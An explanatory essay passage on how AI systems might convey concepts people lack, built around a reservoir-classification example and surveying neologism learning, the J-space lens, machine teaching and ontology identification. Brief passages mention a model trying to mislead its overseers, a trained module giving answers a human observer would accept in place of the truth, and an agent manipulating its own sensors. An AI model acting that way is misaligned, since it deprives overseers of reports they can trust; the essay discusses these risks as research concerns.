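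Some new words convey a human concept to the machine. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Google's language model Gemma nearly always picks 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it would find a randomly chosen number only about 20 per cent of the time. A new word trained to mean "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

Another word carries information the other way, from the model to people, which is the direction the operator needs. Gemma answered each of a set of instructions several times and rated its own answers. The researchers trained a word, *w*, on the contrast between the answers it rated highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" *w*, the reply was effusive, and when they asked for one that was "extremely not" *w*, Gemma refused. Refusals were often the answers it had rated lowest. On average, Gemma rated "extremely" *w* replies 3.8 out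 of 5 and "extremely not" *w* replies 3.2. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives most things a 4. Still, people learned something about what Gemma treats as good, and they could describe it in existing words such as "effusive".

This method trains a single embedding, which can only draw on what the frozen model already computes. If the reservoir pattern exists only in the water system's network, training a word for it in a separate language model would not teach that model the pattern. The company would need a system that both has the distinction and uses language.

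### Asking the model what its word means

In the "effusive" case, people had to read the answers and work out what they had in common. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found that a model can sometimes do this itself. After training a word, they asked the model for synonyms of it or for a description of the answers it calls for, and they call the reply a self-verbalization. The training used only examples of the word's use, not descriptions of it.

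A self-verbalization might be made up, so the researchers check it with a plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the model's own description and measure whether the answers change in the same way. A description scores 100 per cent if it closes the whole gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. For flattery, the usual answers were rated 1.6 out of 10 on average and the training examples 8.5, so a description that raised the average to about 5 would score 50 per cent.

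They tested seven concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model. For each concept, they trained a word on 2,100 examples, three for each of 700 questions, and tested it on 100 other questions. To get a long description, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the word and had a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the replies into one prompt. They also tried single-word synonyms.

| Concept | Trained word | Long description | Best synonym |
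|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the trained words, which is an encouraging sign that a system could describe its own distinction. One exception was "like", whose description closed only a third of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even this came from Gemini detecting how often Gemma used "like" in its replies, which would mean that Gemma displayed the concept without describing it.

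The description for wrong answers scored higher than the trained word, but it is a poor account of what the word meant. It is an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with one random word or a string of random characters. Such replies are wrong, but a person reading the description would think the word meant "gibberish", when the training examples were incorrect answers to the questions. A high plug-in score therefore shows that a description produces the behaviour, perhaps in a different way from the trained word, but not that the description is accurate.

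People could already name all seven concepts in the table before the experiment began. In a further test, the researchers trained a word for answers that a Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. This is closer to a machine-only distinction, because people cannot easily judge it by reading. With the new word in the prompt, 67 per cent of Gemma's answers met the standard, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. So a word can pick out a distinction that people would struggle to see, whether or not anyone can say in English what the answers have in common.

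### A synonym that works only on machines

An informal experiment by the same team shows that a description that works for a machine can mislead a person. The team had trained a new word to mean one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. The list included "absence" and "no", which seemed odd but possibly reasonable, and "lack", which seemed less related to brevity. The team tested "lack" anyway by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions.

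The word "lack" cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. Gemma's recipe for tiramisu consisted largely of "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The researchers also tried the word on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had no part in the training, and its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems to people unrelated to a behaviour but reliably causes it in a model.

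Few English speakers would know what to do if asked for "a lack answer", though with hindsight one can invent a link between lacking something and being short. Gemma also suggested "record" as a synonym for one-sentence answers, but that word did not shorten answers at all, so the effect of "lack" is not just a response to odd phrasing.

Some of the other strange synonyms may simply be traces of the words the new embeddings started from. The researchers started each new word in the table from the embedding of "accurate" or "single". For the word that means frequent use of "like", which started from "single", Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". For the word that means short answers, which started from "accurate", they included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". If the water company started its new word from "clean", the model might give "pure" as a synonym.

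The "lack" example shows the risk of phrasing a query in ordinary English. Suppose the water system could use language and its best word for the pattern was "stale". The word might separate the disputed samples almost perfectly when tested on the system itself. But an operator asked whether "clean" should rule out stale water might say that staleness is harmless because the water passes through an aerator later. That answer is sensible for the ordinary meaning of "stale", but it doesn't address the pattern the system found. A query needs a description that the operator understands correctly, and plug-in evaluation doesn't test this because it tries the description only on the machine. The company could test it by giving the operator only the description and then a simulatability test.

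A second AI system would not be a safe substitute for the operator in that test, because two models can interpret a word the same way when people would not. Gemini, for example, also treated "lack" as a request for brevity.

### How much a model can report

Before a system can describe a distinction badly or well, the distinction has to reach the part of its processing that controls what it says. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to measure how large that part is, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the vocabulary, they looked for a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either now or later. They began by calculating, for each layer ℓ,

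*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*ℓ

Here *h*ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and *h*′ for those at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in *h*ℓ would alter *h*′. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects specific to one context. The model has a fixed table, *W*, that turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token, and each row of *WJ*ℓ is the direction for one token. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

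When researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby".

J-space is the researchers' name for whatever they can rebuild by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers split the vectors for whole concepts into a part inside the J-space, which typically carried 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Then they repeated the sport experiment with each part. Exchanging the J-space part put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers in 59 per cent of trials. Exchanging the remainder did so in 5 per cent, and in none once the researchers stopped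 it from affecting the J-space.

Variance does not measure how much information something carries, so it does not show that a model can report only a tenth of what it represents. Information outside the J-space can also enter it and become reportable when someone asks the right question. In one test, the model continued a text and broke the lines at roughly the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46".

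The lens is limited for unnamed distinctions because it has directions only for tokens. "46" was already in the vocabulary, but the reservoir pattern has no token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, though they have extensions for some phrases. The lens might show words close to the pattern, such as "sour", but nobody could tell from the list alone how close they were. These experiments also don't establish whether a question can bring a distinction into the J-space if the language has no word for it.

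In a plain-language summary of the work, Anthropic notes that most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. When the J-space was suppressed, Claude still interacted normally but lost its more complex reasoning. Sorting samples by a learned pattern may well be another task that does not require the J-space. If so, a system could sort every sample correctly but be able to explain little about how it did so.

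The water company could instead train a second language model to take the system's activations as input and describe them in English. Training it would require activations paired with correct descriptions, which people can write only for concepts they have. The second model's accuracy on nitrate and chlorine would therefore be weak evidence of its accuracy on the pattern.

### Noticing that a word is missing

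A system that cannot describe a distinction might at least detect that the operator's words don't cover it. Researchers at Arizona State University have worked on this problem, starting from the view that a machine should explain itself in its user's vocabulary. In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), the user sees the system's plan and proposes a different one. The system then has to explain, using only concepts the user has listed, why the alternative would fail or be worse than its own plan. A classifier for each concept detects whether that concept applies in a given situation.

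One example comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system plans to jump over a skull, and the user asks why the character can't just walk left. To find the reason, the system first lists the concepts that are false at the moment walking left fails, which might be "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "no skull on the left". Then it samples other situations in which walking left works. If a concept is false in one of those, it can't be a requirement for walking left, so the system crosses it off. The character can walk left without a ladder or a key, which leaves "no skull on the left" as the explanation. If the system crosses off every concept, it signals that the user's list is incomplete.

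Explanations in terms of concepts seem to help when the list of concepts is good enough. In one test, people played a puzzle game in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push a box. The 23 players who received these explanations finished in 44 seconds on average, while the 25 who saw pictures highlighting the important areas, always including the switch, took 134 seconds.

The same procedure could be very useful for the reservoir. A disputed sample that rule B rejects has low contaminants, so it meets all the operator's usual requirements for clean water. It may fail some other named condition, such as being clear, but the system can cross that condition off once it finds a cloudy sample that rule B accepts. If the system crosses off every named condition, the operator has no single term for what rule B detects.

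The signal could fail to appear, though, if there are too few samples. An irrelevant condition might then survive by chance, and the system would offer it as the explanation. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, warn of a similar mistake when a system interprets what people want. It may settle on a hypothesis it can state in its existing concepts when it needs a new concept. They suggest that systems always keep some uncertainty about such hypotheses.

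When a system detects that a word is missing, someone has to supply it. This is fairly easy when the user has the concept and the machine lacks it. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) describes PRESCA, a system built for this case. In a simple version of Minecraft, the user wanted an agent to deliver a ladder without entering a storage area, but the agent had no concept of a storage area. PRESCA showed the user situations from the game and asked whether the agent was in the storage area in each. To reduce the number of questions, it used a hint that the agent must be in that area to pick up a broken ladder, which made the moments just before a pickup likely examples. After 303 to 382 questions, the agent completed the task on all ten maps and stayed out of the storage area. The "user" was a program that never made a mistake, so real people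 might need more questions.

In the reservoir case, the machine has a concept that the operator lacks. Going through 300 samples at a minute each would take the operator five hours, about as long as the grandmasters' whole course. That is a practical amount of time, but a person may not be able to learn the concept from 300 labels just because a classifier can. Kambhampati and colleagues foresee that when systems surpass people, the human's vocabulary may be too small for a helpful explanation. They suggest borrowing methods from intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that teach students.

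### Teaching in conversation

Kim and colleagues propose something similar, which they call agentic interpretability. A language model helps explain itself, whereas most interpretability methods inspect a model without its participation. Over a conversation of many turns, the model tracks what the user knows and misunderstands, and offers help before the user asks. The user, in turn, comes to understand better how the model works.

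Their main example of teaching superhuman knowledge is a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can use language. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then introduce a new concept under a name such as "super_chess_37", design puzzles aimed at the player's weak points, and answer questions. The grandmasters, by contrast, studied fixed puzzles and could not ask AlphaZero anything. If the reservoir operator were judging samples by cloudiness, a tutor could notice this and show them a clear sample that had the pattern.

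Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has drawbacks. A conversation follows the user's interests and confusions, so it may never reach some important behaviour of the model. The approach also relies on the model being cooperative. For high-stakes safety work, where a model might be trying to mislead people, they recommend methods that examine its internals directly. They suggest that researchers could also question a model while altering its activations and look for contradictions. A decision about a reservoir may well be high-stakes enough for their warning to apply.

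It would also be hard to tell how well such a tutor works. The operator's replies are part of the method, so each operator would have a different conversation, and comparing them would mix up the tutor's skill with the operators' backgrounds. Other people would also have no fixed explanation to examine. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end, but the summary would again need words for the pattern.

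### The reservoir query in three wordings

If the system has to send the operator one question now, it could use the closest familiar phrase:

*Does "clean" also mean free of early souring?*

The operator can answer the question at once, but it leaves out any difference between early souring and the pattern. The company could add how often the two agree, say on 80 per cent of samples. The operator would then know that "early souring" is an imperfect description, but not whether the other 20 per cent includes the samples that matter.

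The system could avoid this inaccuracy by giving the full rule:

*Does "clean" also mean that the following weighted sum of the forty readings is below 2.6?*

If the pattern is a weighted sum, the operator could use this wording and the list of weights that follows it to work out the exact answer for any sample with a calculator. But the question doesn't connect the sum to anything the operator cares about, such as taste, safety or the health of the fish.

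Or the system could use a new word:

*Does "clean" also mean free of trell, a pattern that no existing term describes?*

This wording shows operators that they don't yet know what the question is about, so they are less likely to confidently answer the wrong question. The word "trell" could also be used in later questions and in conversations with managers. But the question alone doesn't explain what trell is, and the operator would reasonably ask to see some examples.

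## Showing the distinction through examples

When the operator asks for examples of trell, the system has to choose which of its many samples to show, and some will teach the operator far more than others. Researchers call the study of such choices machine teaching. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who knows the boundary between igneous and sedimentary rocks. She can't put that boundary directly into a student's mind, so she picks informative rocks to show. A teacher of this kind must know how to classify each case but doesn't have to be able to write down the rule, which is roughly the water system's position.

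### Two examples or a thousand

Suppose a rule depends on one reading, such as nitrate, and the company has lined up 1,000 samples in order of that reading. Water is clean up to some position and not clean after it. A learner who sees randomly picked samples with their labels knows only that the cut-off lies between the last clean sample and the first unclean one they have seen. Narrowing it down to neighbouring positions would take on the order of 1,000 samples. A learner who can ask questions can start with the middle sample, then ask about the middle of whichever half still contains the cut-off, and so on. Each answer halves the possibilities, so *n* positions take about log₂ *n* questions, or 10 for the company's 1,000.

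A teacher who knows that the cut-off comes after position 637 can show sample 637, marked "clean", and sample 638, marked "not clean". No other cut-off fits both. With a million samples, the learner would need 20 questions to find the cut-off, but the teacher would still need only two examples to show it.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced a general measure of how many examples a teacher needs. They write C for the set of rules that the learner considers possible. A teaching sequence for a rule *c* is a list of labelled examples that fits *c* and no other rule in C. The teaching dimension of C is

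TD(C) = max over all *c* in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for *c*)

The teaching dimension of a set of rules is the smallest number of examples that is enough to teach the hardest rule in the set. For the cut-offs, it is 2.

Some sets of rules that look just as simple are much harder to teach. Suppose there are 100 samples in a rack, and the learner thinks at most one is bad. If sample 40 is bad, the teacher only has to show sample 40. But if all are clean, each sample shown rules out just one alternative, so the teacher has to show all 100. This set of 101 rules therefore has a teaching dimension of 100. Goldman and Kearns prove that the teaching dimension can never exceed the number of rules minus one, so this set is as hard to teach as a set of its size can be. They also show that removing the rule "all are clean" lowers the teaching dimension to 1. The length of a lesson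 thus depends heavily on which other rules the learner considers possible.

The number of examples needed also depends on how the learner generalises. A support vector machine, a common kind of classifier, puts its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Zhu and colleagues point out that two examples can teach it any flat boundary, however many readings there are, if they lie directly opposite each other at equal distances from the boundary. If the reservoir pattern is a weighted sum of forty readings, the machine could learn it from two samples, but a person who studied the same two samples would learn almost nothing about it.

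### When the right rule is not among the candidates

These results assume that C already contains the rule being taught, so the learner only has to work out which of their existing candidates is right. An operator who lacks the concept doesn't have the right candidate, so even a perfectly chosen lesson can mislead them.

Suppose the pattern is present when the weighted sum reaches 2.6. The system shows the operator one sample that scores 2.59, marked "no trell", and one that scores 2.61, marked "trell". A learner who was considering cut-offs on that sum could use the pair to locate the cut-off almost exactly. The operator, however, is considering cut-offs on familiar readings. They notice that the second sample has slightly more nitrate and reasonably conclude that "trell" means nitrate above a certain level, which is wrong even though both labels were correct.

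Further examples can rule out nitrate and every other familiar interpretation. Knowing that none of their ideas was right would help the operator, but they would still have to come up with the right one. Machine teaching doesn't explain how they would do that, so it leaves Fodor's problem unsolved.

Zhu and colleagues stress that the teacher also needs to know the learner's method. In one of their examples, the learner always estimates a flatter slope than the data suggest, so the teacher has to exaggerate the example for the learner to reach the right slope. A teacher that knows only part of how the learner works can test the learner on new cases during the lesson and adjust. Nobody has a complete model of how a person learns from forty chemical readings, so the theory cannot predict how a lesson for the operator would go. Experiments in which people learned to see unfamiliar differences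 are a better guide.

### Teaching with altered pictures

Words often do little to help people tell very similar categories apart. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018), whose test cases included butterflies and retinal scans, reports that the descriptions that come with existing image collections, such as "forehead color", were often too coarse for teaching. Another option is to show the learner the same picture with only the relevant feature changed.

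Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, built a system that makes such pictures. To turn a Monarch butterfly into a Viceroy, a species that is notoriously difficult to tell apart from it, they first convert photographs of both species into lists of numbers. They average the lists for each species and subtract the Monarch average from the Viceroy average. The result, Δ, is a direction much like a concept vector. For a particular Monarch with the numbers *c*, they calculate

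*ĉ* = *c* + *ω*Δ

where *ω* sets the strength of the change. An image generator then redraws the photograph from *ĉ*. It starts from noise recovered from the original photograph, which keeps most other details the same. The learner watches one butterfly change gradually into the other, and sees a dark line appear across the wing.

Three groups of ten students, none of whom knew the subject, studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 new pictures. The first group studied only ordinary labelled pictures. The other two also saw altered pictures, made by the best existing method for one group and by the new system for the other. On butterflies, the average scores were 61.6 per cent for ordinary pictures, 62.8 per cent for the existing method and 87.8 per cent for the new system. On pictures from two kinds of computer simulation of matter falling into a black hole, the averages were 78.6,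 77.2 and 90.8 per cent, in the same order.

The groups were small, and because nobody took a test before studying, these figures compare different people. The differences are still large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them. The first group also did strikingly well on black holes after studying only labelled pictures for three minutes.

The black hole pictures match the reservoir more closely. The altered versions drew attention to how even the wisps of matter were and how prominent the bright ring was, and Chiquier and colleagues report that experts had not identified these features. However, the experts already knew that there were two kinds of simulation and how they differed physically. The students learned new visible signs of a difference that people had created, so nobody needed a new concept to describe the two groups.

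The method also changes whatever else differs on average between the two sets of pictures. When the researchers tried to turn a picture of one grass species into another, the background changed more than the plant, because one species grows in dry places and the other in humid ones. The water company could use the same method to alter a sample's readings until the pattern disappeared, then chart both versions. But if its samples with the pattern were also cloudier on average, the altered readings would also show clearer water, which would encourage the operator to judge by cloudiness.

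### A difference that eye specialists could not see

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye specialists knew of no visible difference. The network had trained on about 1.8 million images and scored an AUC of 0.97, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen man's eye a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing would score 0.5. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot and colleagues have since reached 0.93 with about a tenth as many images.

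Researchers tried to find out which features the network used. Poplin and colleagues mapped the areas that most affected its answers, which were usually the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels. But such maps don't show which feature of an area the network is using, as Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Yamashita and colleagues started from measurements that eye specialists already make. According to the follow-up paper *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a combination of features such as the angles of the vessels, the shape of the disc and the colour around it predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. There was no way to tell whether the networks relied on any of these features.

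Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a network to generate hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ, then tested them on new photographs. They trained the network on 3,306 images, and it reached an AUC of 0.73 on one set of new images and 0.66 on another. They then used software to alter photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these pictures and the maps, they drew up 14 hypotheses about measurable differences. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. Those five were that the vessels in men's eyes were longer in total, had more branches, had more branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and that the area around the disc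 was darker.

To see whether people could use these differences, the researchers recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images. Each participant saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. Participants then had about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short illustrated presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. After the training, they judged another 100 pairs without feedback.

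| Group | Before training | Practice, with feedback | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before training, both groups scored close to chance. Afterwards, nearly everyone did better than chance. There was no untrained control group, but people who started out guessing are unlikely to have learned much from repeating a test without feedback. The evidence of learning is much stronger here than in the grandmaster study, because more people took part, they started near chance, and the correct answers came from patients' records rather than from a machine.

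The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an earlier study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to require years of practice. Researchers found a simple visible cue and explained it to beginners, who soon did as well as the professionals. Finding the cue may often be the hard part, and an operator whose system has already found it could skip that step.

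It is less clear what the participants learned. The five differences are small. Men's eyes had 351 branches on average and women's 335, but the count varied by about 60 from eye to eye in both sexes. If the measurements follow a bell curve, someone who measured the most useful of the five perfectly would pick the right photograph in only about 58 per cent of pairs. Five unrelated differences of these sizes together would raise that to about 65 per cent, but at least three of the five are closely related, since they describe the same network of vessels. The participants therefore did slightly better than the description alone seems to allow. They may have picked up further cues from the practice pairs that nobody had put into words, or the photographs in the test may have differed more than those the researchers measured.

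We also don't know whether people learned the network's own distinction. The study's tests compared men's eyes with women's and did not check whether the network used the five features, although the team said in the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's announcement, *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), that its research "opens the black box of AI". That omission would matter to the reservoir operator, who has to answer a question about the pattern the system found, but not to someone who wants to know how eyes differ.

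Even if the features are the network's own, they account for only part of what networks can detect. Participants had to pick the man's eye from a pair, so their 66 per cent is directly comparable with an AUC of 0.66. That is about as good as the small network they learned from, but far below 0.97. What people learned also turned out to be familiar features, such as darkness and branching, that nobody had thought to connect with sex. The rest may be familiar features too, or it may include something people have no concept for.

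### How much an operator's answers tell the system

The system can also use examples to ask its question. It can present disputed samples, which rule A calls clean and rule B does not, and ask of each one, "Is this clean?", rather than asking whether "clean" means free of trell. *Diversify and Disambiguate* chooses between its heads in much the same way.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each answer on the odds that the operator wants rule B:

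new odds = old odds × P(answer | wants B) / P(answer | wants A)

An operator who cannot see the pattern will say "clean" whichever rule they would want if they understood the difference. The probability of that answer is 1 under either rule, so even a hundred such answers leave the odds unchanged. Answers from an operator who guesses at random, or from the user who labelled every field of grey pixels "not tank", also leave the odds unchanged. But if the system wrongly treated each "clean" as 75 per cent reliable, it would put the odds in favour of rule A at 27 to 1 after three answers and at about 59,000 to 1 after ten.

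Suppose that the operator has had lessons and that each answer matches the rule they want 75 per cent of the time, whichever rule that is. Their errors are independent, and the two rules start out equally likely. Each answer in favour of a rule then multiplies its odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each answer for the other rule divides them by 3, so the odds depend only on how many answers one rule leads by. A lead of one gives odds of 3 to 1, a lead of two gives 9 to 1, and a lead of three gives 27 to 1. The system needs a lead of three to reach 95 per cent confidence, which is odds of 19 to 1. The right rule's lead grows by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per question on average, so this takes about 3/0.5 = 6 answers. If the system stops as soon as either rule leads by three, it will settle on the wrong one about once in 28 times.

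Six questions would take the operator a few minutes, but that number assumes 75 per cent accuracy, and the retinal study measured 66. At that level, each answer multiplies the odds by only 1.9, and the system would need about 15 answers. The retinal participants also had the easier task of comparing two photographs. On the standard model of such tests, people who choose correctly in 66 per cent of pairs would be right about 61 per cent of the time on single photographs, and the system would need nearly 30 answers from them. Even 30 questions is a modest number if the errors are independent.

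### Errors that come together

The errors may well not be independent. Suppose the lesson had a 75 per cent chance of teaching the operator the right cue, which makes all their answers right, and a 25 per cent chance of teaching a misleading cue, which makes them all wrong. Each answer alone still has a 75 per cent chance of being right. But the first answer brings the odds to 3 to 1, and the rest add nothing, because they were bound to agree with it. A system that treated six such answers as independent would put the odds at 729 to 1.

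More generally, if *s* is the chance that the lesson has reversed the operator's answers in this way, no number of questions can raise the odds above (1 − *s*)/*s*. If *s* is 10 per cent, the limit is 9 to 1. Odds of 19 to 1 are possible only if *s* is 5 per cent or less.

A lesson can cause trouble without going wrong so completely. For example, an operator who would want rule B might judge samples by cloudiness, a shortcut that works on most of them. If the system happens to ask about five disputed samples from a dry week, all five will be clear and the operator will call them clean. If the system assumes that each answer is independently right 75 per cent of the time, it would calculate odds of 243 to 1 in favour of rule A. Asking more operators who had taken the same lesson wouldn't help, since they would probably all be looking for cloudiness.

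The company can reduce this risk by asking about samples from different seasons and different parts of the reservoir. It can also test whether the operator recognises the pattern and check whether any mistakes cluster.

### Sorting samples and knowing whether the difference matters

In the calculation, an answer is correct if it matches the rule the operator wants. Lessons can't teach that rule directly, because someone can recognise the pattern without knowing whether water that has it counts as clean.

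Delavari and colleagues chose patients' sex for the retinal studies because medical records nearly always include it, and they accept that recognising it in a photograph has little clinical use. But in their 2025 study of people with diabetes, the maps for women's eyes highlighted the centre of the retina, while those for men's eyes highlighted the disc and the outer vessels. Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetic eye disease may develop differently in women and men, with women perhaps more prone to swelling at the centre. If so, the difference could affect how doctors diagnose and treat the disease. The participants could not have learned this by practising sorting photographs, because it depends on what happens to patients later.

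An operator who is good at spotting trell might likewise have no idea whether it harms anyone. Their answers to "Is this clean?" could then reflect little more than how the lesson was worded. If the lesson labeled samples containing trell as "not clean", the operator would learn to call them that, and the system would mistake its own labels for the operator's wishes. Neutral labels such as "trell" and "no trell" avoid this problem, but the operator would then need some other basis for deciding whether a sample is clean.

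## Translating between two ways of dividing up the world

An operator who can recognise trell in a table of readings still has to connect it with something they care about. The most direct help would be a translation from the system's model of the reservoir into the operator's own. Researchers have studied such translations mainly so that people can question a machine. When the machine queries a person instead, the translation has to run the other way, and one that works in one direction may fail in the other.

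### Two models with the same observations

An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or machine uses to model the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner's model has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The system's model might lack that variable and instead have one for every point in space, which records what is there. The two models share only the video from the vault's camera and the list of actions the system takes.

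We can write S for the states of the world that the owner considers possible, P for the probability the owner gives each one, and O(*s*) for what the owner would observe in state *s*. The system has its own S′, P′ and O′. The two models can give every observation the same probability yet use completely different terms to describe what produces the observations. An ontology mismatch occurs when terms of one model have no ready equivalent in the other.

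A translation is a function *c* that takes each state in S′ to a state in S. Translating the diamond's location is simple. The system finds the point that contains the diamond, then checks which of the owner's regions that point lies in. More generally, the system can work out in its own terms what is probably true, apply *c*, and answer in the owner's terms. Finding *c* is called ontology identification, and Christiano and colleagues consider it a crucial part of getting a system to report what it represents as true. A separate danger is that training might instead produce a module that skips *c* and gives whatever answer a human observer would give.

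Even a perfect *c* discards information. Suppose the system tracks bacteria and the owner has never heard of them. Then *c* maps countless different arrangements of bacteria to the single state "Alice is ill", and the course of her illness looks random to the owner. This loss doesn't matter for a question like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", because the owner asked it in their own terms. But a question about a distinction that only the machine makes is about the information that *c* discards.

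### Six states of water

A small example shows when a query can be translated without loss. Suppose water has only six possible states, numbered 1 to 6, and the operator has three words for them: "clear" for 1 and 2, "cloudy" for 3 and 4, and "muddy" for 5 and 6. By joining words with "or", the operator can describe 2³ = 8 sets of states, including the empty set and the set of all six. A machine's categories might relate to these words in three ways.

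| Machine's categories | Example | Sets the machine can pick out | How many of those the operator can describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the operator's | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} | 4 | 4 |
| Subdivide the operator's | {1}, {2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 16 | 8 |
| Cut across the operator's | {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 1} | 8 | 2 |

If the machine merges the operator's categories, it can always state its query, for example, "By *clean*, do you mean only clear water, or cloudy water as well?" The query could still be too long. Forty yes-or-no readings have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a machine category might be an arbitrary collection of them. In the worst case, the category contains half of the combinations, so listing either its members or what it leaves out would take about 550 billion entries.

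If the machine subdivides the operator's categories, the operator cannot express some queries, however many words they use. "Clean" might mean state 1 alone or states 1 and 2 together, but every description in the operator's words covers both states or neither. Jade is a historical example, because until the nineteenth century people did not know that the word covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that in 1763 the owner of a lump of jadeite had told a machine to guard it, and one of the machine's plans would turn the lump into nephrite. If the owner asked whether the jade would still be there, the true answer would be yes, even if the difference between the minerals would matter a great deal to them.

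The machine could at least warn the owner. It could check whether its answer stays the same under many ways in which people might later refine the word "jade". If the answer changes under any of them, the machine could output, "Yes, but this leaves out a difference you have no word for." The owner would then know there was something to ask about, but not what it was. A machine with much finer categories than ours might have to attach this warning to almost every answer.

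When the machine's categories only partly overlap the operator's, the machine can give only loose bounds. The category {2, 3} contains half of the clear water and half of the cloudy water. The operator can learn that it never includes muddy water, but no combination of "clear", "cloudy" and "muddy" describes it exactly.

The function *c* exists when each machine category falls inside one of the operator's, as happens when the machine subdivides the operator's categories. The machine can then answer every question the operator can ask, but it can't express all of its own queries in the operator's terms. If it merges the operator's categories instead, it can express all of its queries but can't determine whether a sample is clear or cloudy. Solving ontology identification would therefore let people get answers from machines, but it wouldn't make it easier for machines to put their own queries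 to people.

The reservoir is a case of subdivision. The system tracks both the familiar contaminants and the pattern, so it splits the operator's low-contaminant samples in two. It can give the exact boundary as a weighted sum only because both models share the forty readings as observations. If it inferred something that the readings did not determine, it couldn't give even that sum.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model

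Instead of asking, a system could translate the operator's goal automatically. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that adopts a better model of the world after its goal was defined in the old one. For example, its goal might be to maintain a temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, when it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic. Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings would avoid the problem, because these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent whose goal concerned only its sensors might manipulate them.

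De Blanc looks for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state is U(φ(state)). φ can also map a new state to several old ones with different probabilities. He also looks for a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse.

A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its situation into the old model, work out the result there, and translate it back. Let T₀ˣ be the table of probabilities with which action *x* leads from one old state to another, and A₀ the table of what the agent sees in each old state. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the same tables for the new model. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

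Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the columns of two tables. (The printed formula has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms. This version follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

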